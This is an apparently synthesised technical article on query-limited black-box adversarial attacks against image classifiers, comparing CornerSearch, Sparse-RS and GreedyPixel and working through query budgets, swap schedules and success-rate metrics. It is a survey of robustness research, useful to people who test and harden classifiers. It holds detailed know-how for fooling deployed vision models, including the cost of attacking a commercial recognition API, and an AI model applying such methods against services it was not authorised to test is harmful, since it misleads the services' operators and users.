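# Exploration versus exploitation in query-limited black-box attacks on image classifiers

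## What does a query-limited attack have to decide?

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus", the wrong answer is the wrong class. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model in full, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to submit inputs and read the predictions. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with a small change to each pixel, but a black-box attacker has to learn this through queries. One query consists of sending one image to the classifier and receiving its answer.

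How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the classifier returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score for every class. In a label-only attack, often called decision-based in the literature, the attacker sees only the predicted class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is usually much harder. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, by painting thin strips over roughly 1% of each photograph. With up to 10,000 queries per image, their untargeted attack succeeded on 92.8% of images, and their targeted attack, with randomly assigned target classes, succeeded on 31.8%.

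Queries are scarce because each one takes time, may cost money and counts against a service's rate limits. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) gives the price of Google's image-recognition service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and tested only 50 images there for that reason. At that price, 10,000 queries on one image come to $15. Researchers therefore set a query limit, the most queries an attack may use on one image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) already called 10,000 standard, and attacks published in late 2026 still use it. Such a limit counts all queries equally, but *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents label-only attacks for cases where some queries count for more than others.

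The other limit applies to the image. A pixel-limited attack may change at most k pixels, but it may give each one any colour. Fifty bright specks on a photograph are visible but do not alter what it shows, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *Sparse-RS* (2022).

### The search problem

Score-based attacks steer by the margin:

margin = score of the true class − highest score of any other class

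If a classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox", the margin is 0.35, the true class's score minus the highest other score. An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, because another class then scores higher than the true one. Under a pixel limit, the attack has to find at most k pixels to change, and a colour for each, that achieve this before it runs out of queries.

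An attack that changes only a few pixels has to choose them from a very large number of combinations. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, is 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels. A photograph from ImageNet, the usual large collection with 1,000 classes, has 50,176 pixels at the common size of 224 by 224. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from the CIFAR-10 image and about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 from the ImageNet photograph, before any choice of colour. Croce and colleagues reduced the colours to eight, with red, green and blue each fully off or fully on, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible positions. With a limit of 10,000 queries, an attack that changed one new pixel per query would cover a whole CIFAR-10 image in about a tenth of its queries, but only about a fifth of an ImageNet photograph in all of them.

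Under label-only access, the attacker can't see the margin, and attacks often start with an image that already fools the classifier but differs from the original in many pixels. They then restore original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack and notes that finding the smallest set of changed pixels is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. An attack limited to a few thousand queries therefore aims for a set that fools the classifier, even if it isn't the smallest.

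### One step, three decisions

Most of these attacks repeat a single step, which revises the changed set, meaning the pixels altered in the attack's current best image. The attack proposes a swap that restores q pixels of the changed set to their original colours and alters q other pixels instead. It queries the classifier with the resulting image, then keeps the new set or goes back to the old one. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, fit 29 query-based attacks of many kinds into a similar loop, with a query, a new perturbation and an acceptance check. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats every pixel-limited attack as a local search made of a proposal rule and an acceptance rule. An attack may use several queries to build one proposal, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, so steps and queries need not match one for one.

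People use "exploration" and "exploitation" loosely for three different choices inside that step, and it helps to pull them apart.

One decision is which proposed changes to keep. Under greedy acceptance, the attack keeps a change only if it improves the measured loss, which in a score-based attack is usually the margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much this choice alone can matter in a simplified model with 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. If it moves blindly and accepts every step, at most about one step in 70 million produces a success. If it swaps one blindly chosen pixel at a time but keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average.

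The 300 comes from adding up the waits for each new helpful pixel. If the attack starts with no helpful pixels, any pixel it swaps out is useless, and 50 of the 1,004 pixels outside its set are helpful, so the first gain takes about 20 queries. Once it has nine helpful pixels, it has to drop one of the 11 useless ones among its 20 and pick up one of the 41 helpful ones still outside, which takes about 45 queries. The waits add instead of multiplying because the attack never loses a helpful pixel it has gained.

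The model assumes that the effects of pixels simply add. For single swaps on real classifiers this comes close: the same work found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 between the effect of a swap and the summed effects of its two halves. The advantage of greedy acceptance survives on real networks as well. When the researchers made their own attack accept every candidate, it left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test images unbroken. (That attack uses gradients, so it is not a black-box attack, but its acceptance rule needs only the scores.)

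An attack must separately decide which pixels to try next. Exploration means querying unseen pixels, which no query has yet altered, or little-tested ones. Exploitation means querying combinations of influential pixels, whose alteration has already moved the classifier's output towards an error. Whether a search is greedy in which changes it keeps doesn't determine how it chooses new pixels. The blind 300-step search and the random-search attack Sparse-RS, for example, are both strictly greedy in what they keep but ignore what they have learned when choosing new pixels.

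The attack must also choose q, the number of pixels to replace at once. A large q tests many replacements per query but reveals only their combined effect, so an influential pixel is discarded if the others replaced with it make the overall result worse. With q = 1, the attack learns the effect of each swap but uses a query for each one. Square Attack and Sparse-RS both begin with large changes and shrink them on a fixed schedule. Croce and colleagues compare this to shrinking the step size in ordinary optimisation, where big steps reduce the loss quickly and small ones refine a nearly finished solution. The value of q does not by itself determine how much the attack explores, because a swap of ten pixels may bring in ten unseen ones or ten that the attack has tried before.

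### Eight queries on a sixteen-pixel image

An invented picture has pixels numbered 1 to 16, and an attacker may turn at most 2 of them white and make at most 8 queries. The clean image has a margin of 0.50. Turning pixel 3 white lowers the margin by 0.20, pixel 7 by 0.10 and pixel 12 by 0.35. These effects add up, and the other pixels have no effect. Only pixels 3 and 12 together bring the margin below zero. The attacker doesn't know these effects and can only read the scores. Each cell of the table gives the two altered pixels and the resulting margin.

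| Query | Explores throughout | Exploits from query 5 | Exploits from query 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2: 0.50 | 1, 2: 0.50 | 1, 2: 0.50 |
| 2 | 3, 4: 0.30 | 3, 4: 0.30 | 3, 4: 0.30 |
| 3 | 5, 6: 0.50 | 5, 6: 0.50 | 5, 6: 0.50 |
| 4 | 7, 8: 0.40 | 7, 8: 0.40 | 7, 8: 0.40 |
| 5 | 9, 10: 0.50 | 3, 7: 0.20 | 9, 10: 0.50 |
| 6 | 11, 12: 0.15 | 3, 8: 0.30 | 11, 12: 0.15 |
| 7 | 13, 14: 0.50 | 4, 7: 0.40 | 3, 11: 0.30 |
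| 8 | 15, 16: 0.50 | 4, 8: 0.50 | 3, 12: −0.05 |

The attack that only explores tries every pixel, including the two it needs, but has no queries left to combine them. An attack can't start by exploiting because it hasn't found anything yet, so the one in the middle column explores for four queries and then works only with the two pairs that changed the margin. It finds the best combination within those pairs, at 0.20, then spends its last three queries confirming that nothing else in them is better, and never tries pixel 12.

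The attack in the last column stops exploring after six queries because the drops it has seen, 0.20 and 0.35, would together exceed 0.50. Its changed set is now pixels 11 and 12. It replaces 12 with 3, but the margin rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so it rejects the change. The result shows that pixel 3 caused the earlier drop of 0.20 and that pixel 11 contributes nothing, so the attack uses its last query to replace 11 with 3 instead. The example favors this attack. If the strong pixel were number 16, exploration would take all eight queries to find it, and in a real network, drops measured in separate queries may not add up this way.

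By 2017, researchers had described attacks on classifiers as exploration followed by exploitation, though not for images. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, proposed Seed-Explore-Exploit. The attacker starts from one or two known inputs, probes the classifier up to a fixed budget while learning only whether it accepts or rejects each probe, and then uses the results to launch a much larger batch of attacks. They tested it on tabular data such as spam and network-intrusion records. (The "exploratory" in their title is an older term for any attack on a model after training, as opposed to one that corrupts the training data.) Their budget covers only exploration, whereas in an image attack exploring and exploiting queries count equally against the budget.

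Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, counted exploration and exploitation queries toward the same limit. Their method is related to bandit methods, which are used for repeated choices under uncertainty. It scores each candidate by its predicted value plus a bonus for the prediction's uncertainty, then queries the candidate with the highest score. Against a neural-network spam filter, it needed 16 queries at one setting where random search needed more than 400. They left open whether the method would scale to images.

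### How researchers count success

The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within its limits. Researchers normally attack only images that the classifier already classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of test images and an attack succeeds on 80% of those, the success rate is 80% and the robust accuracy is 18%.

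Neither figure means much without the limits set on the attack, and *Back in Black* (2021) warns against comparing success rates across papers that set different limits. The unit in which a limit is counted also matters. With k = 50, Croce and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 4.2% when k counted whole pixels, and to 11.2% when it counted single colour channels.

Query counts are easy to misread because many papers average them over successful attacks only, which leaves out the images that used the most queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this when they compared their Square Attack with an earlier method, SimBA-DCT, on the classifier Inception v3. Both attacks spread changes over the image under a limit on their total size. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%.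 On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. If each failure is counted as the full 10,000 queries, the averages over all images are about 3,970 for SimBA-DCT and 1,730 for Square Attack.

Zheng and colleagues found that some images are hard for every attack they tested, which they attribute to the images' distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. An attack that gives up on these images improves its average over successes, because that average excludes the images it failed on.

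Gupta and colleagues count each failed attack as having used the full query limit. This is fairer, but it makes the average depend heavily on the limit. In their targeted tests on ResNet-50, a rival attack that places a single patch averaged 4,790 queries under a limit of 5,000 and 9,359 under a limit of 10,000, mostly because it succeeded on only 7.6% and 10.8% of images. The median has a similar weakness. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that it equals the limit whenever fewer than half the attacks succeed. Li and colleagues also plot success rate against the number of queries used, which is harder to misread. If an attack commits too early to the first influential pixels it finds, its curve would rise steeply at first and then level off at a low success rate.

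## Does it pay to test every pixel first?

An attacker who doesn't know which pixels matter could test each one alone, rank them all, and then combine the best. This plan finishes all the exploration before any exploitation. On the sixteen-pixel image, looking at every pixel used up all eight queries. Real attacks usually have thousands of queries, which is enough to test every pixel of a small image.

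### CornerSearch

The CornerSearch attack, from Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), follows this plan. It sets one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours that Sparse-RS uses, making one query per colour. It then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far each lowers the margin, and ranks them again for each wrong class. The attack stops if a single change fools the classifier.

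Otherwise it draws k changes at random from the top N of a ranking and applies them together. At each draw, the change in place i has the probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, which Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, the top-ranked change has a 1.99% chance of being picked at each draw, and the lowest-ranked has a 0.01% chance. The top 30 changes together account for about half of the draws. The attack tries pairs of changes first, then larger sets, until the classifier makes a mistake or the set reaches a maximum size.

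CornerSearch draws each combination of pixels independently of earlier ones. If ten pixels almost fool the classifier, the attack still discards that combination, whereas a search with greedy acceptance would keep it and try to replace the weakest pixel. Croce and Hein chose this design because it can't get stuck with a bad combination and because it can send many images to the classifier in one batch.

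On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images and changed a median of two pixels. The white-box attacks in the same comparison each changed a median of at least 11. The attack was also tested on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. There it succeeded on 93.3% of images with a median of 50 pixels changed, but took 953 seconds per image.

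### What a full survey costs

Testing eight colours at each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, it takes 8 × 224 × 224 = 401,408 queries before the attack tries any combination of pixel changes. That is about 40 times the usual limit of 10,000, and at $1.50 per 1,000 queries it would cost about $600 for one image.

Attacks that estimate the gradient have the same problem. The basic method, finite differences, raises one colour value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two scores. It needs two queries for each of the three colour values of every pixel. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) calculates that a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries. These produce only one gradient, which is out of date once the attack changes the image. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes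 the number of queries the basic method needs as prohibitive.

Another version uses far fewer queries by shifting all the pixels at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that this reduced each step from two queries per colour value to two queries in total. Those two queries give only one number, the change in the loss along that direction, so the attack learns little about any single pixel until it has combined the results from many directions.

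Croce and colleagues compared both approaches with their random search, Sparse-RS, which swaps in randomly chosen pixels and keeps only improvements. They attacked two standard ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with k = 50. For gradient estimation, they used PGD₀, which takes a gradient step and then restores all but the k pixels that the step changed most. The table gives robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so a higher figure means a stronger attack.

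| Attack | Query limit | Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | about 600,000 | 100 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | 10,000 | 500 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| Random search (Sparse-RS) | 10,000 | 500 | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Random search did best, using a sixtieth as many queries as CornerSearch. CornerSearch ran on only 100 images because it takes so much computation, so its robust error of 72.0% could be off by about nine points, but random search's was 24 points higher. Robust error also makes the weaker attacks look more effective than they are, because it includes images that the networks get wrong without any attack, here between a fifth and a quarter of the total. On the images that the networks classified correctly, PGD₀ with estimated gradients succeeded on 49.1% for VGG-16 and 38.0% for ResNet-50, while random search succeeded on 97.6% and 94.6%.

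Half of the random-search attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded within 150 queries. Each query changes at most 50 pixels, so those attacks tested at most 7,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 15%.

More careful exploration didn't rescue PGD₀. When Croce and colleagues averaged more directions at each step, it succeeded about as often and used more queries. Even with exact gradients, as a white-box attack, it reached only 87.0% and 81.2%. (White-box attacks have improved since. In the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a newer one beat Sparse-RS on three of five ImageNet networks at k = 50.)

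### Good pixels are enough

Why can random search get away with skipping the survey? Croce and colleagues answer this for a simplified classifier whose score is a weighted sum of d features, each either on or off. To be sure of finding the k most damaging features, an attack has to measure all d of them. But suppose any k of the m most damaging will do. An attack that swaps one random feature at a time and keeps improvements then needs on average

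(d − k) · k · Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

queries. The formula can be tried on an image the size of an ImageNet photograph, with d = 50,176, k = 50 and only one possible change per pixel. A full survey costs 50,176 queries whatever m is.

| What the attack has to find | Average queries for random search |
|---|---|
| Exactly the best 50 pixels | about 4,000,000 |
| Any 50 of the best 265 | about 50,000 |
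| Any 50 of the best 1,500 | about 7,700 |

So in this model, the survey takes fewer queries than random search only if the attack needs pixels from roughly the best 0.5%. If the best 3% are good enough, random search needs less than a sixth as many queries as the survey. Real networks are not weighted sums, and the formula doesn't determine how good the pixels have to be for a given image. The ImageNet results suggest that on ordinary networks the pixels usually don't have to be the very best.

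### CornerSearch on small images

CornerSearch also loses to random search on CIFAR-10, where its survey takes 8,192 queries, so image size may not be the only reason it loses on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues compared the two attacks with k = 24 on two networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to resist them. They gave CornerSearch more than 17,000 queries per image and random search 10,000. CornerSearch reached robust errors of 59.3% and 64.9%, and random search reached 85.7% and 81.0%.

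In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) found the same on more networks. With k = 20, CornerSearch left eight adversarially trained networks with robust accuracies of 26.7% to 43.8%, while Sparse-RS left them with 6.1% to 18.8%. On a network without adversarial training, the two attacks performed almost equally, leaving robust accuracies of 1.2% and 0.0%.

The number of pixels needed probably explains much of this difference. When two pixels are often enough, a ranking nearly solves the problem, because a few hundred draws from the top of the list will cover most of the promising pairs. But an attack that needs 20 pixels can choose them from a list of 100 in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways, and CornerSearch tries about ten thousand of these without using the results to guide later tries.

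This also means that the survey may not be the reason CornerSearch does worse. CornerSearch differs from random search in two ways, since it measures every pixel first and it never improves on a combination. An attack that ranked all the pixels and then refined the best set by greedy acceptance would show which difference hurts performance, but neither comparison includes such an attack. CornerSearch also aims to change as few pixels as possible, so a test that lets every attack change 20 or 24 pixels doesn't measure what it does best.

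### GreedyPixel

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) merges the survey with the attack. The attacker computes the gradient of a substitute model, another network trained for the same task, on the original image. This uses no queries to the target. The attack then goes through the pixels from the largest gradient to the smallest. It tries eight colour changes on each pixel and keeps the best one if it lowers the margin.

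One full GreedyPixel pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, the same number as CornerSearch's survey. But it tests each pixel on top of the changes it has already kept, so it doesn't need a separate phase for combining them, and it can stop as soon as the margin drops below zero.

Wang and colleagues designed the attack mainly for a different limit. It may change every pixel in the image, but each colour value by only 4/255, which people rarely notice. Under that limit they varied the number of queries:

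| Images | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 100.0% |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 60.0% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 89.2% |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 98.1% |
| ImageNet | 400,000 | 99.9% |

With the highest limit on ImageNet, the attack used 23,003 queries on average, enough to test about 2,900 pixels, or 6% of a photograph. Testing every pixel first would have taken 17 times as many queries. But with 10,000 queries, the attack could test only 1,250 pixels.

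The order of the pixels matters most when the attack can't finish a pass. With 20,000 queries on ImageNet, GreedyPixel succeeded on 54.9% of images when it took the pixels in random order and on 60.0% when it ordered them using the best of three substitute models. As a white-box attack, with the target's own gradients, it reached 86.1%. A good order can therefore raise the success rate substantially, but these substitutes achieved only a small part of that gain. On CIFAR-10, where 20,000 queries are enough for more than two passes, every order reached 100%.

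GreedyPixel does badly when the number of pixels it can change is limited. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it with a limit of k = 20 pixels on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image. GreedyPixel left 48.2% to 69.4% of the test images correctly classified, compared with 5.8% to 18.2% for Sparse-RS. On five ImageNet networks with k = 50, the ranges were 19.0% to 58.6% for GreedyPixel and 5.3% to 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

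The comparison is partly unfair to GreedyPixel, which wasn't built to choose a small set of pixels. To keep it within the limit, the researchers used only the top k pixels in its ranking. With k = 20, one pass takes 160 queries. After that, the attack can only recolour the same 20 pixels, however many queries remain, and it never tries the other 1,004. The test also favoured GreedyPixel in one respect, because the ranking came from the target's own gradients. The figures therefore measure an attack that commits to a well-informed ranking before its first query.

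Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect under their own limit. When they let the attack change only the top 10% of pixels on CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 100% to 29.9%. With the top 50%, it was 97.6%. In another test, they refreshed the order at intervals and sent the attack back to the top of the list. Doing this after every 100 pixels cut the success rate to 40.0%, because the attack hardly ever reached the pixels further down. Doing it after every 500 left the rate at 98.8%.

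The top of the list isn't enough, partly because a gradient describes very small changes and a pixel-limited attack makes very large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well gradients rank new pixels by the drop in margin they actually produce, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation was between 0.11 and 0.28 on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.17 and 0.12 on the five ImageNet networks. Those gradients came from the image the attack had already altered. A ranking made once, on the original image, has the further weakness that it can't account for later changes.

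### When a survey is affordable

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 queries and reserves half of them for combining pixels. The other 5,000 are enough to test every pixel of a 25 by 25 image with eight colours per pixel, or of an image about 70 by 70 with one colour per pixel. The attacker can therefore test all of a CIFAR-10 image only with one colour per pixel, and can't test all of an ImageNet photograph either way.

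Testing pixels in groups reduces the number of queries a survey needs. *DeepSearch* (2019), an attack that spreads small changes over the image, divides the picture into square blocks and changes all the pixels in a block together, so it can test each block with one query. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, surveying an ImageNet photograph would take 784 queries. However, the result for a block combines the effects of 64 pixels, so a strong pixel may go unnoticed if its neighbours push the score the other way. An attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels would also need more queries to find which pixels in a promising block affected the score.

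A full survey therefore suits small images on which changing one or two pixels may be enough. It also suits people who test their own network and pay almost nothing per query. For them, CornerSearch has the advantage of looking for the smallest change that works, whereas Sparse-RS always uses all k pixels.

An attack that tries only the first k pixels in a fixed order saves the queries needed to test every pixel, but it can no longer correct the ranking. With k = 20, it never tries the 21st pixel, even if it has already found that several of the first 20 have no effect.

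## How does random search divide its queries between new and kept pixels?

Sparse-RS picks every new pixel at random, so it has no ranking to correct. Rastrigin described random search as an optimisation method in 1963. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in Square Attack, and Croce and colleagues adapted it in Sparse-RS to attacks with a pixel limit.

### One run, query by query

The attack's first query changes k random pixels, each to a random one of the eight extreme colours. It then makes swaps under greedy acceptance until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out. Each swap restores q of the changed pixels and alters q others, both chosen uniformly at random, and gives the newly altered pixels random extreme colours. The attack changes as many pixels as the limit allows and uses extreme colours because Croce and colleagues expected larger changes to fool the classifier sooner.

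Every query after the first explores and exploits at the same time, because it tests q new pixels together with k − q kept ones. With k = 50 and q = 2, for example, 48 of the altered pixels are kept from earlier queries and two are new.

The kept pixels are also the attack's only record of how individual pixels have performed. For each image, the code that Croce and colleagues released stores the changed pixels with their colours, a list of all the other pixels, and the best result so far. When the attack rejects a swap, the new pixels return to that list, and when it accepts one, the pixels they replaced do. The attack is therefore as likely to pick a pixel that worsened the result at query 400 for query 401 as it is to pick one that it has never changed. Later attacks, such as BruSLeAttack, add a record of how pixels have performed.

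A kept pixel also keeps its colour. If a pixel is well placed but has a poor colour, the attack can only fix this by dropping the pixel and happening to draw it again later, which could take tens of thousands of queries on an ImageNet photograph. However, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that its gradient-guided search was no stronger when it spent a quarter of its steps adjusting the colours of kept pixels. That search starts each pixel with a well-chosen colour, so an attack that picks colours at random might gain more.

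### A swap that shrinks on a timetable

The number of pixels swapped, q, is a fraction of k that falls as the queries run out. The starting fraction determines the whole schedule. The table shows the schedule for a limit of 10,000 queries and a starting fraction of 0.3, which Croce and colleagues used for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Even the first swaps use only half the starting fraction.

| Queries | Share of changed set swapped | Pixels swapped, k = 50 | Pixels swapped, k = 150 |
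|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 15% | 7 | 22 |
| 50 to 200 | 7.5% | 3 | 11 |
| 200 to 500 | 6% | 3 | 9 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 5% | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.75% | 1 | 5 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 3% | 1 | 4 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 2.5% | 1 | 3 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 2% | 1 | 3 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 2 |

(The pixel counts follow the released code, which rounds down. The paper describes rounding to the nearest whole number, which would make a few of them larger by one.)

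With k = 50, the attack uses nine tenths of its query limit swapping one pixel at a time, but with k = 150 it always swaps more than one. Its swap size shrinks by a smaller factor than in Square Attack, which halves the changed area eight times, to 1/256 of its starting size.

Only the query number and the limit determine q. An attack that has nearly succeeded by query 60 still swaps three pixels, and one that has made no progress by query 5,000 still swaps one. The query numbers in the left column scale in proportion to the limit. With a limit of 1,000 and k = 50, for example, single swaps begin at query 100 instead of query 1,000. The attacker therefore has to choose a limit before the first query.

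The attack explores a much smaller share of a large image than of a small one. Over a full run of 10,000 queries on an ImageNet photograph with k = 50, the timetable adds up to about 11,700 pixel draws. These cover about 10,500 different pixels, a fifth of the photograph. On a CIFAR-10 image with k = 24, the same starting fraction gives about 10,100 draws from only 1,024 pixels, so each pixel is drawn about ten times.

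Most attacks that succeed end long before that. Half the attacks on ResNet-50 with k = 50 have succeeded by query 150. At that point an attack has drawn only about 700 pixels, or 1.4% of the photograph, compared with the 15% ceiling given earlier.

### How long single swaps take

The simplified model behind the figure of 300 queries gives a general formula for the number of queries that single swaps need. Of an image's N pixels, h are helpful. Each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and the others don't affect it. The attack keeps a changed set of k pixels and succeeds once r of them are helpful.

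Suppose it holds j of them. A swap lowers the margin only if the attack drops a useless pixel and picks up a helpful one. The changed set contains k − j useless pixels, so the first event has a probability of (k − j)/k. Outside the set there are N − k pixels, of which h − j are helpful, so the second has a probability of (h − j)/(N − k). The attack draws the two pixels independently, so the probabilities multiply. An event with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, which makes the average wait for the next helpful pixel

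k(N − k) / ((k − j)(h − j)).

The attack never loses a helpful pixel, so its average total is the sum of these waits from j = 0 to r − 1.

This is the same sum that Croce and colleagues derived for finding k of the m most damaging features, except that this one stops at r. Their proof also shows that the helpful pixels don't have to be equally strong. Each only has to lower the margin more than any useless pixel does, because the attack then still accepts every swap of a useless pixel for a helpful one. They compare the problem to the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random cards until a set is complete.

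In the earlier example, with 1,024 pixels, k = 20, 50 helpful pixels and 10 needed, the waits grow like this:

| Helpful pixels held | Chance of dropping a useless one | Chance of picking up a helpful one | Average queries to the next gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 20.1 |
| 3 | 85% | 4.7% | 25.1 |
| 6 | 70% | 4.4% | 32.6 |
| 9 | 55% | 4.1% | 44.5 |

The last four of the ten waits make up just over half of the 300 queries. (A random start usually saves a little, since 20 random pixels contain about one helpful one on average.)

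The attack slows down mostly because it becomes more likely to drop pixels that are already helping. Between the first gain and the last, the chance of dropping a useless pixel falls by almost half, while the chance of picking up a helpful one falls by less than a fifth. Near the end, 45% of the queries remove a pixel that was already helping, so they can't succeed whichever new pixel they add.

If all 20 pixels had to be helpful, the average would rise to about 2,070 queries. The last pixel alone would take about 650, because only one of the 20 would still be useless by then and 19 out of 20 swaps would drop a helpful one. An attack that needs only half its pixels to be helpful avoids this stage.

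### How many pixels to swap at once

Larger swaps are more likely to find helpful pixels, but also more likely to discard those the attack already holds. When k = 20, a starting fraction of 0.8, which some later tests use, means replacing 16 pixels. If the attack holds no helpful pixels, it has none to discard, and replacing 16 finds at least one about 56% of the time, compared with 5% for a single swap.

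Once it holds nine, replacing 16 removes 7.2 of them on average and brings in 0.65. Greedy acceptance then rejects the result, so the attack loses a query but keeps its pixels. The same model gives the chance that a swap of any size leaves the attack with more helpful pixels than before:

| Pixels swapped at once | None held | 5 held | 9 held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
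| 4 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 33.6% | 2.9% | 0.17% |
| 16 | 56.1% | 0.23% | about 1 in 1.4 million |

The best of these swap sizes falls from 16 pixels to four and then to two as the attack accumulates helpful pixels, so it makes sense to shrink the swap during the attack. Swaps that are too small waste some queries early on, but swaps that stay too large do more harm because they nearly stop the attack's progress.

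If the attacker knew how many helpful pixels it held and always chose the best swap size, the average would fall from 300 queries to about 185 or fewer. Most of that reduction comes early; by the time the attacker holds nine helpful pixels, the best swap size raises the odds only from 2.2% to 2.4%. A real attacker sees only the margin, so it can't count helpful pixels. A fixed schedule therefore has to rely on the number of queries used as a rough estimate of that count.

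For k = 20 and a starting fraction of 0.8, under the released schedule, the attack replaces eight pixels with new guesses at each of the first 50 queries, four up to query 200, and only one from query 2,000. In the model, this switch to single swaps comes too late, because they would have finished the attack long before then. However, success is easy in the model because one pixel in 20 is helpful.

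### How well real networks fit the model

This arithmetic depends on the effects of pixels adding up. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) checked this on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The researchers stopped a search on each network partway, at images it had not yet broken. From those images, they measured the effect of adding one pixel, dropping one pixel, and doing both in the same swap.

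The correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 given earlier come from this test. The lowest was for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and all the others were at least 0.98.

The test covered only swaps of one pixel for another. It gives no direct evidence about swaps of 8 or 16 pixels, where the pixels have more chances to interfere with each other. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the amounts match exactly. The table of swap sizes is therefore less certain than the figure of 300 queries for single swaps.

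Two other simplifications matter more in practice. The model treats every pixel as either helpful or useless, though real pixels don't divide so neatly, and it assumes that a helpful pixel gets its best colour at once. Sparse-RS actually picks one of eight colours at random. If a pixel helped in only two of the eight, each wait would be about four times as long, and the 300 queries would become about 1,200.

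The same paper compared random extreme colours with colours chosen from the gradient, placing new pixels at random in both cases. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the search accepted pixels with gradient-chosen colours 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as pixels with random colours. On the ImageNet networks, the ratio was only 1.06 to 1.22. Random colours therefore waste many queries on some CIFAR-10 networks but few on the ImageNet networks.

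The work also estimated how often a blind single swap would lower the margin, given a well-chosen colour, on images that had survived up to step 1,000:

| Networks | Share of blind single swaps that help |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, nine adversarially trained | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 5.2% |
| ImageNet, four adversarially trained | 9.1% to 15.6% |

The share of useful swaps in the worked example, 2% to 5%, falls between the shares for the two kinds of image. On photographs, even hard ones, useful swaps are common enough for a blind search to keep improving. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, only about one swap in 500 would have helped. These shares count small and large improvements equally, so a network with a high share isn't necessarily easy to fool.

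### What happens when the timetable changes

Croce and colleagues tested the timetable on VGG-16, with k = 50, 100 and 150. They first tried nine starting fractions from 0.01 to 1. The success rate was close to 100% for all of them, though slightly lower for the largest. Starting fractions from 0.1 to 0.4 needed the fewest queries, with small trade-offs between the average and the median.

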